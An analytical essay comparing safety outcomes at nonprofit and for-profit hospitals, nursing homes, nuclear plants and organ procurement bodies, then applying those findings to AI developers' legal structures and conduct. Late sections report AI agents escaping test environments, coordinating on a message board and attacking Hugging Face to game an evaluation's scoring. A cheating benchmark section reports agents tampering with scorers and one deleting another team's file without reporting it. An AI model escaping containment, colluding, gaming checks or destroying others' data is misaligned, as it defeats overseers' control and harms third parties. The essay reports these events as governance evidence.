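Hospitals, nursing homes and dialysis centres do much the same work whether they are companies or nonprofits, so researchers have compared the two for decades. Most of their results favour nonprofits, though often by small amounts. Results from nuclear power and organ donation give less reason to distrust the profit motive.

### Why a nonprofit might cut fewer corners

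The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the best-known explanation in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Some buyers can't tell what they are getting, a problem he called "contract failure". For example, someone who pays a relief agency to feed a hungry family overseas never sees the food arrive, so a dishonest agency could send half of it and keep the rest of the money. Hansmann argued that such buyers prefer a nonprofit because its managers can't pocket what they save by cutting quality. His theory was the standard answer for five decades, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025), which returned to the question after OpenAI announced plans to become a for-profit.

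The economists Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) built a simple model of this idea in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*. A seller collects the price and then chooses a level of quality that no court can check. Cutting quality saves money but also has other drawbacks for the seller, such as a bad conscience or a worse reputation. A company's owner keeps every dollar saved, while the head of a nonprofit can enjoy the savings only as perks, such as a nicer office or longer holidays, which are worth less to her than cash.

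Suppose the manager of a nursing home could save $100,000 a year by dropping the second night nurse, and that the guilt would be as bad for her as losing $60,000. If she owns the home, she keeps the full $100,000, so she drops the nurse. If she runs a nonprofit, she can take the savings only as perks. If a dollar of perks is worth 40 cents to her, the savings are worth $40,000, so she keeps the nurse. In general, she cuts quality when *d* × *s* is more than *b*, where *s* is the money saved, *d* is what each dollar saved is worth to her (1 if she owns the home), and *b* is the dollar equivalent of her guilt and any harm to her reputation.

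The nonprofit's advantage disappears if *d* is 0.7, because the savings are then worth $70,000 to its manager and she drops the nurse too. It also disappears if she feels no guilt and has no reputation to lose. Glaeser and Shleifer say their prediction holds only if cutting quality brings in money, has a non-financial downside for the manager, and hurts the buyer, employee or donor. The founder must also be unable to convert the nonprofit into a company later and collect the profits.

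Even then, buyers may not need a nonprofit seller. Luxury carmakers protect the quality of their cars so they can keep charging high prices. Diamond sellers are also for-profit businesses, but buyers can have a stone graded by the Gemological Institute of America, a nonprofit.

*Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026), a law journal article, rejects the whole approach. It argues that poor quality saves effort as well as money, so nonprofit managers will cheat to gain leisure even if they can't gain income. This is a good objection when the problem is laziness. A manager who never checks whether the night nurse turned up gains the same free time at a nonprofit as at a for-profit company. But when the main gain is money and the manager has some conscience, the smaller financial reward at a nonprofit can still change her decision. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect less skimping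 to save money at nonprofits, but not less neglect.

### Hospitals and dialysis centres

The physician P. J. Devereaux led several reviews of this evidence, and his team blacked out each study's results before deciding whether to include it. Their review of American hospitals combined 14 studies of adults that adjusted for differences such as how ill the patients were. The risk of death was 2 percent higher at for-profit hospitals than at nonprofit ones, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range that fits the data) of 0.3 to 3.8 percent (Herrera, Rada and colleagues, 2014, *Does Ownership Matter?*). If 50 of every 1,000 patients died at a nonprofit hospital, about 51 would die at a for-profit one.

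A gap that small could arise because for-profit hospitals treated slightly sicker patients than the records showed. But thinner staffing may explain part of it, since in two of the hospital studies the gap shrank when researchers also adjusted for staffing, from 6 to 4 percent in one and from 3 to 1 percent in the other. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71 percent of nurses at for-profit hospitals reported unsafe staffing levels, compared with 54 percent at nonprofits, although the for-profit hospitals had higher operating margins.

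Dialysis centres, which clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, showed a larger gap. *Comparison of Mortality Between Private For-Profit and Private Not-For-Profit Hemodialysis Centers*, by Devereaux, Schünemann and colleagues, reviewed eight American studies with data from 1973 to 1997. Six showed significantly more deaths at for-profit centres. The main estimate, which combined four of the studies to avoid counting patients twice, was an 8 percent higher risk of death at for-profit centres (plausible range 4 to 13 percent). The researchers calculated that this would mean about 2,500 extra deaths a year in the United States, with a plausible range of 1,200 to 4,000.

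Later research is less consistent. *Comparative mortality of hemodialysis patients at for-profit and not-for-profit dialysis facilities* followed patients who started dialysis between 1998 and 2003 and found similar death rates at both kinds of centre. In *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations*, which began with about 400,000 patients, those at nonprofits went into hospital 4 percent less often, but the difference disappeared once the researchers also adjusted for factors such as whether patients had seen a kidney specialist before starting dialysis. A later meta-analysis of nine studies, covering more than a million patient-years, again found higher odds of death at for-profit centres, by about 7 percent.

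The results for patients who started dialysis between 1998 and 2003 also depend heavily on what researchers measure. For-profit centres did better at clearing waste from the blood and raised patients' haemoglobin more, sometimes above the recommended level, but they had fewer patients on the waiting list for a transplant. A centre loses a customer when a patient gets a new kidney, so the theory would predict this sort of neglect, although patients at for-profit centres may also have been less suitable for transplants.

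Heart attack patients had mixed results too. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports that 6.26 percent of patients at for-profit hospitals died during their first stay, compared with 6.53 percent at nonprofits. Treatment at the for-profit hospitals also cost over $4,000 less, but patients there were more likely to be readmitted within 30 days. Which type of hospital did better therefore depends on whether a researcher counts deaths during the first stay or readmissions.

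Herrera and colleagues examined 15 reviews of ownership in health care and set aside six for major flaws. In the other nine, for-profit providers had higher death rates than nonprofits and received higher payments, but the evidence on quality and efficiency was inconclusive. Only one of the 15 had no important limitations.

### Nursing homes and private equity

Nursing homes fit Hansmann's theory especially well because many residents are too frail or confused to judge their care or move elsewhere. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies with results from 1965 to 2003. Every statistically significant difference favoured nonprofits in 40 of the studies and for-profit homes in only three.

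Nonprofit homes had 11 percent more or better-qualified staff than for-profit homes. In hours alone, the difference was about 25 minutes of care per resident each day. The odds that a resident had pressure ulcers, the sores people get from lying too long in one position, were 9 percent lower in nonprofit homes (2 to 17 percent). Nonprofits also used physical restraints less and had fewer violations at government inspections, but chance could explain both differences.

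Findings from other countries are mixed. *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality* found that the risk of death was 13 percent higher for residents of for-profit homes in Australian cities and 17 percent higher for those in nearby regional areas. They were no more likely to make an emergency visit or an unplanned trip to hospital. In Sweden, *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* found no significant difference between for-profit and nonprofit homes.

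None of these studies assigned residents to homes at random, which weakens their findings. Families who choose a nonprofit may be richer or visit more often, and the people who start nonprofits may already care more about quality. Glaeser and Shleifer expect caring founders to prefer the nonprofit form. If they are right, a good record among nonprofits partly reflects the people who run them, and forcing a less caring owner to adopt the form would do less good than the averages suggest.

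Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) got around part of this problem in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*. They studied private equity firms, which use a lot of borrowed money to buy companies and usually aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. The study covered about 12,400 American nursing homes and 4.2 million Medicare patients on short stays between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of the homes.

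When the researchers compared the same homes before and after a private equity purchase, they found that deaths during a stay or in the following 90 days rose by only about 2 percent. But the homes had also started to take healthier patients, who should have died less often. To account for this, the researchers compared patients by how close they lived to a private equity home, since people tend to choose a home nearby and where they live has little to do with their health. This comparison gave an 11 percent increase in deaths.

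The homes also cut the hours of nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, by 3 percent, and their interest payments more than tripled. They hired more registered nurses, and some patients did slightly better than before. Gupta and colleagues could not fully rule out that private equity firms chose unusual homes to buy. They think these owners would probably behave differently if the government, which provides about three-quarters of a typical home's revenue, rewarded good results for patients. This fits the argument that lawmakers can steer profit-seeking companies.

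Every home in their study was already for-profit, so the study compares stronger and weaker pressure for profit, not companies and nonprofits. The stronger pressure seems to have caused deaths.

*Hospital Staffing and Patient Outcomes After Private Equity Acquisition* (Kannan, Bruch and colleagues, 2025) compared 49 hospitals bought by private equity firms with 293 similar hospitals. After the purchases, deaths of Medicare patients in emergency departments rose by 7 per 10,000 visits relative to the other hospitals, an increase of about 13 percent, while spending on the departments' salaries fell by 18 percent. A 2023 study by the same team found that patients had more falls and infections after such purchases, although slightly fewer died in hospital. The hospitals had begun to treat younger patients and transfer more of them elsewhere, which could explain why fewer died.

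### Nuclear plants that had to compete

From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sell electricity in competitive markets. Some critics expected the new owners to neglect safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared changes in unplanned shutdowns, fires, workers' exposure to radiation and other safety measures at the sold reactors with changes at the ones utilities kept. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and by some measures it improved, even though the plants ran for more of the year.

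Most of the old owners were also companies with shareholders, so this is another comparison of stronger and weaker profit incentives. State regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, so customers paid for many of the utilities' mistakes. The new owners earned nothing from a reactor while it was off. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, worth $960,000 at $40 each. An owner who prevents a ten-day shutdown by replacing a worn pump saves almost $10 million in revenue.

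The same incentive can work against safety when the safe choice is to shut down. In late 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio to close for an inspection by the end of the year. Its owner, FirstEnergy, persuaded the commission to wait until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The delay earned the company several more weeks of revenue, but it exposed both the company and the plant's neighbours to the risk of an accident.

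Hausman's results also come from an industry with an unusually strong regulator. The NRC keeps inspectors at every plant and can order a reactor to close. Without those inspectors, an owner could save money by hiding a fault instead of fixing it. Her measures also cover fairly common events. Researchers can't tell from them whether the sales raised the chance of a meltdown from one in 10,000 years to one in 5,000, because meltdowns are too rare.

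### Nonprofits that chased a number

In the United States, organ procurement organisations arrange donations from people who have died or are near death. Federal law requires them to be nonprofits, and each is the only one serving its territory. If removing the profit motive were enough to protect vulnerable people, these organisations should be among the safest in medicine.

In July 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services published its findings on the organisation that served Kentucky and parts of neighbouring states. Investigators had reviewed 351 authorised donations that did not go ahead. They found worrying features in 103, including 73 patients who showed neurological signs incompatible with donation. At least 28 patients may not have been dead when staff began the process of recovering their organs. In September, the department moved to close the organisation serving Miami,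 citing unsafe practices, poor training and too few staff.

The Kentucky figures show that a nonprofit can put people in serious danger. They don't show how often donations go wrong, because the investigators chose cases in which somebody had stopped the donation. They also can't show that a company would have done better, since no for-profit organisations do this work.

One likely reason is a 2020 rule under which officials rank these organisations by how many donors and transplants they produce, and the worst performers can lose their territories. The government had good reason to do this, because people were dying on waiting lists while some organisations let usable organs go to waste. But a coordinator may raise the count by pushing ahead with a doubtful case, and lowers it by stopping because a patient has moved his head. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that medical workers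 in 19 states had described disturbing cases and linked them to the push for more transplants. Rewarding whatever is easiest to measure can be dangerous even in organisations without shareholders.

Nobody outside was well placed to notice. Donors were unconscious, and families couldn't choose another organisation. The network that runs the national transplant system had already looked into the Kentucky organisation and found no major concerns. Glaeser, in *The Governance of Not-for-Profit Firms*, argues that this weakness is common in nonprofits because the only check on their managers is a board that rarely answers to anyone outside. He thinks the main thing stopping nonprofits from being run for their staff's benefit is competition for customers, which organ procurement organisations don't face.

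### How far the findings carry to AI

AI developers resemble each of these industries in some ways, but none of them in every way that affects safety.

| | Can users judge safety? | Who checks from outside? | Who mostly suffers the harm? | How strong is competition? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nursing homes | Poorly, because many are frail | Government inspectors, and programmes that pay most of the bills | Residents | Varies from town to town |
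| Nuclear plants | No, since the electricity is the same | A federal regulator with inspectors on site | Workers and neighbours | Strong on price for the plants that utilities sold |
| Organ procurement | Hardly at all | Federal agencies that can withdraw certification | Donors and patients who need organs | None within a territory |
| Leading AI developers | Everyday faults, yes; rare dangers, no | Officials with less knowledge and power than the NRC | Users for some harms, strangers for others | Intense, for customers, staff and capital |

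AI differs most from nursing homes in that many of the people in danger aren't customers. In Hansmann's theory, buyers who fear poor quality choose a nonprofit, and their business keeps it going. A programmer who wants help with her code may never think about whether the same model could help a criminal attack a water company, and she has little reason to pay extra for a developer that checks. A nonprofit's directors would still have less to gain from skipping the check, but the nonprofit would need someone other than its customers to pay for it.

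Glaeser and Shleifer think dependence on donors is probably the strongest reason to choose the nonprofit form, and OpenAI began with donors. Their model also predicts that the form becomes less attractive as a business becomes more profitable, because a nonprofit's founder can benefit from profits only through perks such as nice offices, and each additional perk is worth less. OpenAI's later history fits this, although it needed investors' money long before it had large profits.

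OpenAI also no longer meets the model's condition about conversion, because its staff can own equity. An engineer with $5 million in shares can gain cash from a hasty release, so her *d* is close to 1, whatever the charter requires. The good record of nonprofit nursing homes, where nobody holds shares, is therefore weak evidence of how she will behave. The private equity studies may be a better guide to today's developers because they compare companies under different amounts of financial pressure. They suggest that it matters how much a developer has borrowed and how soon its investors want their money back, even if its legal form stays the same.

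The nuclear evidence is encouraging only if accidents cost AI developers money quickly. A reactor with a fault stops earning, but a developer can often keep selling a faulty model while it prepares a fix. It loses revenue mainly when it delays a release to look for faults, so its incentives are closer to FirstEnergy's in 2001 than to those of a reactor owner with a worn pump. If a regulator could take a model off the market after a serious incident until outside inspectors were satisfied, the developer would have more reason to find faults early but also, as with fines for near misses, more reason to hide them.

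The effect of competition is harder to judge. Gupta and colleagues cite research finding that private equity firms increased nurse staffing in competitive markets and reduced it where nursing homes had few rivals. Families can see how many nurses are on duty, so a home can attract residents by hiring more. AI developers can similarly win customers with a faster or more accurate model. But they can't win many by reducing a danger that customers never see, and time spent on it may help a rival. Competition might therefore make models more reliable in daily use but rare disasters more likely.

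These studies measured deaths, sores, staffing and fires. None measured whether outsiders could understand the owners' decisions, so they can't show whether profit makes safety decisions clearer. But they are evidence against the idea that an obvious motive is enough to protect people. An owner who cuts nursing assistants' hours while paying off a large debt has an obvious motive, and officials who knew what private equity firms wanted still did not prevent the extra deaths.

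Diamond sellers can openly seek profit because a separate nonprofit grades the stones. An independent nonprofit could likewise test frontier AI models without having to build them. But a diamond stays the same after grading and its buyer wants to know its quality, whereas a developer can change its model the day after the test and its customers may not care about the result. The tester would therefore need the right to retest models, and someone would have to make developers act on the findings.

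## What AI developers' conduct shows

If legal form strongly affected safety, developers with different legal forms should behave differently when caution costs them money. Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic give their public missions very different legal weight, so comparing their behaviour is a rough test. Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, made this comparison in her study for the AI Now Institute, an independent research group. The institute published it on November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

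### Three structures under the same pressure

Lévesque compares the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with the companies' conduct. All three present AI as too important to leave to ordinary corporate incentives, but she concludes that they end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest".

She attributes this to the cost of training and running the models. Anthropic had raised over $30 billion by September 2025. Its stock market listing and a private sale of shares then brought in more than $107 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). In *Coming Soon* (2026), her announcement of the study, Lévesque argues that structures meant to balance commerce with wider responsibilities can't withstand this kind of pressure, and that listed companies will have even less reason to put their missions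 first. The one advantage she sees in a listing is that campaigners can use shareholder activism and securities law to hold a company to its word.

Her finding is a problem for supporters of profit as well as supporters of a mission. If developers with missions choose money whenever it conflicts with their mission, outsiders can predict them as easily as they can predict Alphabet. The second premise of the case for profit, that a profit-seeker's motive is easier to read, would then hardly distinguish one developer from another.

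But "any" is too strong, since Anthropic gave up a military contract in 2026 over how the Pentagon could use its models. Releases are also easier to see than delays, because a developer may spend an extra month testing a model without outsiders knowing. OpenAI's safety committee had delayed models, but the public learned this only because Kolter testified about it in Musk's lawsuit.

Outsiders also struggle to tell when a company has chosen money over its mission if the company decides what the mission requires. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society. Google included its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 share prospectus, and critics have since accused it of abandoning the motto, which never had legal force.

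### Grades and legal forms

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades developers on safety twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used American school grades, in which an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

| Developer | Legal form | Overall grade (points) | Governance grade | Overall grade in winter 2025 |
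| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust that elects some directors | C+ (2.66) | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit's control | C (2.28) | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary corporation | C (2.01) | C- | C |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | For-profit company, China | D- (0.88) | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of an ordinary corporation, China | D- (0.87) | D- | D- |
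| xAI | Part of an ordinary corporation | F (0.65) | F | D |
| DeepSeek | For-profit company, China | F (0.47) | F | D |
| Mistral | For-profit company, France | F (0.33) | F | Not graded |

The two developers with legal protection for a mission came first and second, but the scores are weaker evidence for such protection than that ranking suggests. OpenAI is only 0.27 points ahead of Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind is 1.36 points ahead of xAI, a gap five times as large, even though both belong to ordinary corporations.

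The ranking is also partly circular. One of the four governance indicators is whether a company's legal setup includes enforceable commitments that put safety above profit, so a developer with a mission-protecting structure can earn a better grade just for having it. Without governance, the other five letter grades average about 2.5 points for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google DeepMind. The order stays the same, but OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind nearly disappears.

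Some of the remaining indicators reward openness, or agreement with the institute's outlook, more than safety. Companies gained credit for answering its survey, which only five of the nine did, and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report about themselves, and that poor disclosure can be hard to tell from poor safety. A secretive but careful company would therefore get a worse grade than it deserved.

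Grades also changed at companies whose legal form stayed the same. Between the winter and summer editions, Meta rose from D to D+ and xAI fell from D to F, though both were for-profit companies without a protected mission throughout that period. OpenAI fell from C+ to C after completing its restructuring.

xAI's legal form was itself hard to discover. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) described it as a Nevada benefit corporation, more than a year after it had given up that status. The description noted that Nevada's attorney general can sue a benefit corporation that strays from its mission, a power Delaware's lacks over PBCs. Outsiders can hardly use a company's form to predict its decisions if a group that studies these companies closely doesn't know what the form is.

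### Promises to pause

Developers with different corporate structures have retreated from promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported an index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such promises. Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

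Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need. From 2023, the policy required the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, no longer committed Anthropic to pausing alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It promised regular public reports on risk instead.

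OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's policy, now allowed it to relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and make sure the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

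Under the new clause, a careless rival's lead is a reason for OpenAI to loosen its precautions. This almost reverses an older promise in the company's charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project with similar values if it came close to building AGI first (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Both responses could be sensible, but OpenAI has to decide whether a rival is careful or careless, and it has a strong interest in finding that its rivals are careless.

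At Anthropic, the board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so people chosen to protect the mission had a chance to object. At OpenAI, a staff Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on dangerous models, but executives can override it. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power. The institute also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against its executives' wishes.

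Anyone can see what changed in these documents by comparing the old and new versions, but the reasons for the changes are harder to check. Anthropic argues, in effect, that the world is safer if it leads, which outsiders can't check without knowing the size of its lead and how far a pause would have set it back. Reviewers complained that several frameworks still use qualitative thresholds. A company that promises to act on a "significant" risk can keep its promise without acting by judging the risk moderate.

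These changes fit Lévesque's conclusion because each one makes it easier to keep earning money. They fit Cowen's account equally well, since a founder who sincerely believed that humanity needed his company in the lead would also want to drop a promise to stop.

AI company leaders have also begun to speak in favour of a joint pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option within days of each other in 2026, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support it. But every proposal required several companies in several countries to stop at once under terms that others could verify, and no company offered to pause first. None of the proposals defined what would start or end a pause.

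### The Defense Department's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department is the best recent example of a developer choosing principle over revenue. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, asks who at Anthropic can say no when commerce and the mission conflict, and in this dispute Amodei did.

In early 2026, the department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude without the company's restrictions. Anthropic had ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei publicly refused the demand in February, arguing that such surveillance was incompatible with democracy and that current models were too unreliable to control such weapons. The company lost a contract worth up to $200 million.

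That was only about 0.6 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, but the company was risking much more. The department labelled it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to any business that also worked for the military. Anthropic challenged the label in court. A director who cared only about revenue would probably have looked for a compromise.

The refusal may still have had commercial benefits. A public stand against autonomous weapons can attract customers and help a company keep researchers who would otherwise leave. But Amodei couldn't have known that the benefits would exceed the losses, so the decision is better evidence of principle than a promise that risked little.

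OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the breakdown. It said its contract protected the same two limits and its engineers would help enforce them. Critics doubted that the wording was strict enough. Both companies were PBCs with a mission and special arrangements to protect it, so someone who knew only their legal forms would not have predicted that one would lose the customer and the other would gain it.

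Outsiders could check Anthropic's refusal unusually well because the customer confirmed it, but they can check very little about how the military uses the models it has. During the American campaign against Iran, reports linked Claude to a strike on a school in Minab. According to the Future of Life Institute, journalists pressed Amodei about one such attack, which reportedly killed around 120 children, and he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system. He added that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

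This weakens the case as an example of safety winning, because a developer can hold firmly to one limit while relaxing others that get less attention. Anthropic refused two uses at real cost, but its remaining rule allowed a use that its reviewers found deeply troubling, and the company couldn't find out whether its model had contributed to the deaths. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military work.

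### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's most serious known accident came from a test rather than a product. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to investigate.

METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged messages on a board they had set up. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them so they could get a better result without doing the work.

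The relevant decisions at OpenAI came before the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody there chose to launch. People decided how strictly to isolate the agents and whether to carry on after the warning signs in May. Stricter isolation would have taken staff time and might have slowed the evaluation. The published evidence doesn't show whether anyone weighed this against the danger. If nobody considered that tradeoff, this was closer to the moral naivety that de Bruin Cardoso found in charities than to a choice of money over safety.

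The accident also involved a weakness that the index had pointed out earlier that month, when it advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before using its models widely inside the company rather than afterwards. Safety frameworks concentrate on releases because that is when customers and criminals can get hold of a model. But a developer may run its most capable models on thousands of tasks before releasing them, when people outside the company have less chance to notice mistakes.

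METR's investigation let outsiders check much more than a company statement would have, but it had limits. The data left out a small fraction of the agents' activity, and OpenAI redacted some quantitative detail to protect its intellectual property. The investigators had over a thousand extremely long transcripts, so they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They also worked from a set list of seven questions.

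California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot". A court could order OpenAI to hand over records that METR never saw, including any that show what managers knew in May. Because the allegation concerns safeguards, a state could presumably bring a similar case against Alphabet or SpaceX. The nonprofit's control of OpenAI didn't prevent the break-in, and it may make little difference to the lawsuit.

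Anthropic had similar trouble. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both companies reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into other companies. The two developers had the best grades in the index. Other developers may have had no such incidents, or may have missed them or not disclosed them. Counting disclosed incidents therefore risks making the more open companies look more dangerous.

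Safety measures also hindered the victim, Hugging Face. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that when the company tried to analyse the attack with American models, their guardrails blocked some of the work, so it used a freely downloadable model from Z.ai. Z.ai received an F for risk assessment. Precautions that stop criminals can also stop defenders, which is one reason to judge a developer by more than how often its models refuse.

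### The three dismissed researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

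The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the explanation given was that the problem lay in how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

The two accounts could both be partly true. Suppose a researcher sends an outside evaluator a test result that shows a new danger, along with details of an unreleased model that the evaluator doesn't need. She has broken a confidentiality rule, as the company says, but she has also warned someone about a risk. Whether the dismissal was reasonable would depend on how serious the leak was, how clear the rule was, and whether the company had overlooked similar leaks by people whose opinions it found more comfortable.

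Outsiders would need the messages, the policy and the investigation's findings to judge this. OpenAI has good reasons not to publish some of that material, including the privacy of the people involved. But the company was the employer, the investigator and the judge, and it had an interest in the result. An independent review for the Foundation's safety committee would be more convincing, though most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

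The case also shows a limit of the rule that the company's directors must consider only the mission when making safety decisions. Executives can treat a dismissal as a personnel matter rather than a safety decision, even if it removes people who would have warned the directors about a dangerous model. A committee that can halt a release needs employees who will tell it when it should.

Ordinary companies have the same problem. The index gave Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable marks, but criticised the company for suppressing dissent, including by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement that forbids a former employee to criticise it. Neither a mission nor a profit motive seems to make managers welcome embarrassing criticism.

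### How often the models cheat

Another way to compare developers is to test their models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating can mean tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

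The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, while xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent. Taken alone, these results could support the claim that mission-led companies build safer models.

Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Neon's rate is twice that of Claude Fable 5.2 and Flash's is 15 times as high, so a comparison between the two developers depends heavily on which Google model is used. Because both Google models come from a corporation whose directors have the same legal duties to the same shareholders, differences in training, size and price can clearly matter more than the company's charter.

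The test is also weak evidence of why a company released a model. Cheating agents annoy paying customers, so a developer that cared only about sales would want to reduce cheating too. A developer might also train its models very carefully and still release them recklessly. OpenAI had the lowest cheating rate in December, yet it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face in July.

Other tests found more cheating in OpenAI's models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in July that every model it tested tried to cheat on at least some of its cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of tests, according to Axios. The institute used different tasks and an older model, so the two figures can't show whether OpenAI has improved. The difference between them shows how much a developer's apparent safety can depend on the model and the test.

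### Why the record can't settle the question

There are too few developers to separate the effect of legal form from luck. Only two of the nine in the index have strong formal protection for a mission. If legal form had no effect and the grades were random, those two would still take the top two places among the five American developers one time in ten.

AI developers' corporate structures also mix profit with a public mission. If Anthropic delays a model, observers could attribute the delay to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, its founders' consciences or concern for its reputation. No frontier developer is now a pure nonprofit, so there is no current example of the structure that supporters of the profit motive argue against. OpenAI was a pure nonprofit until 2019, but its models were far weaker then and the stakes much lower.

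Developers don't make their decisions independently. The reasons Anthropic and OpenAI published for weakening their promises follow the logic of the racing model. Four companies weakened their pledges, but each may have done so partly because of the other three, so the four cases are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. They show that none of the companies' structures protected a promise against competition. A mission-protecting structure might still work better in an industry with less rivalry or with rules that bound everyone.

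Founders also choose their own structures, which makes it hard to separate a structure's effect from the founders' own views. The nursing home studies had the same problem. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety, then created a company with a trust. They would probably have been more cautious than average even if they had owned an ordinary corporation. To measure the trust's effect, we would have to give one to a founder who didn't want it, such as Musk, and see whether his decisions changed.

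More information about ordinary decisions would help, especially about delays and refusals that currently go unreported. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Three bills in Congress would go further and create a regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. If auditors asked every developer the same three questions about each major decision (who made it, what it cost and what the staff had advised), researchers could compare companies' answers for the first time.

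Much would depend on who chooses and pays the auditors. An AI developer that hires its own auditor could get reports as falsely reassuring as those of the pollution auditors in Gujarat, whether it was seeking profit or pursuing a nonprofit mission.
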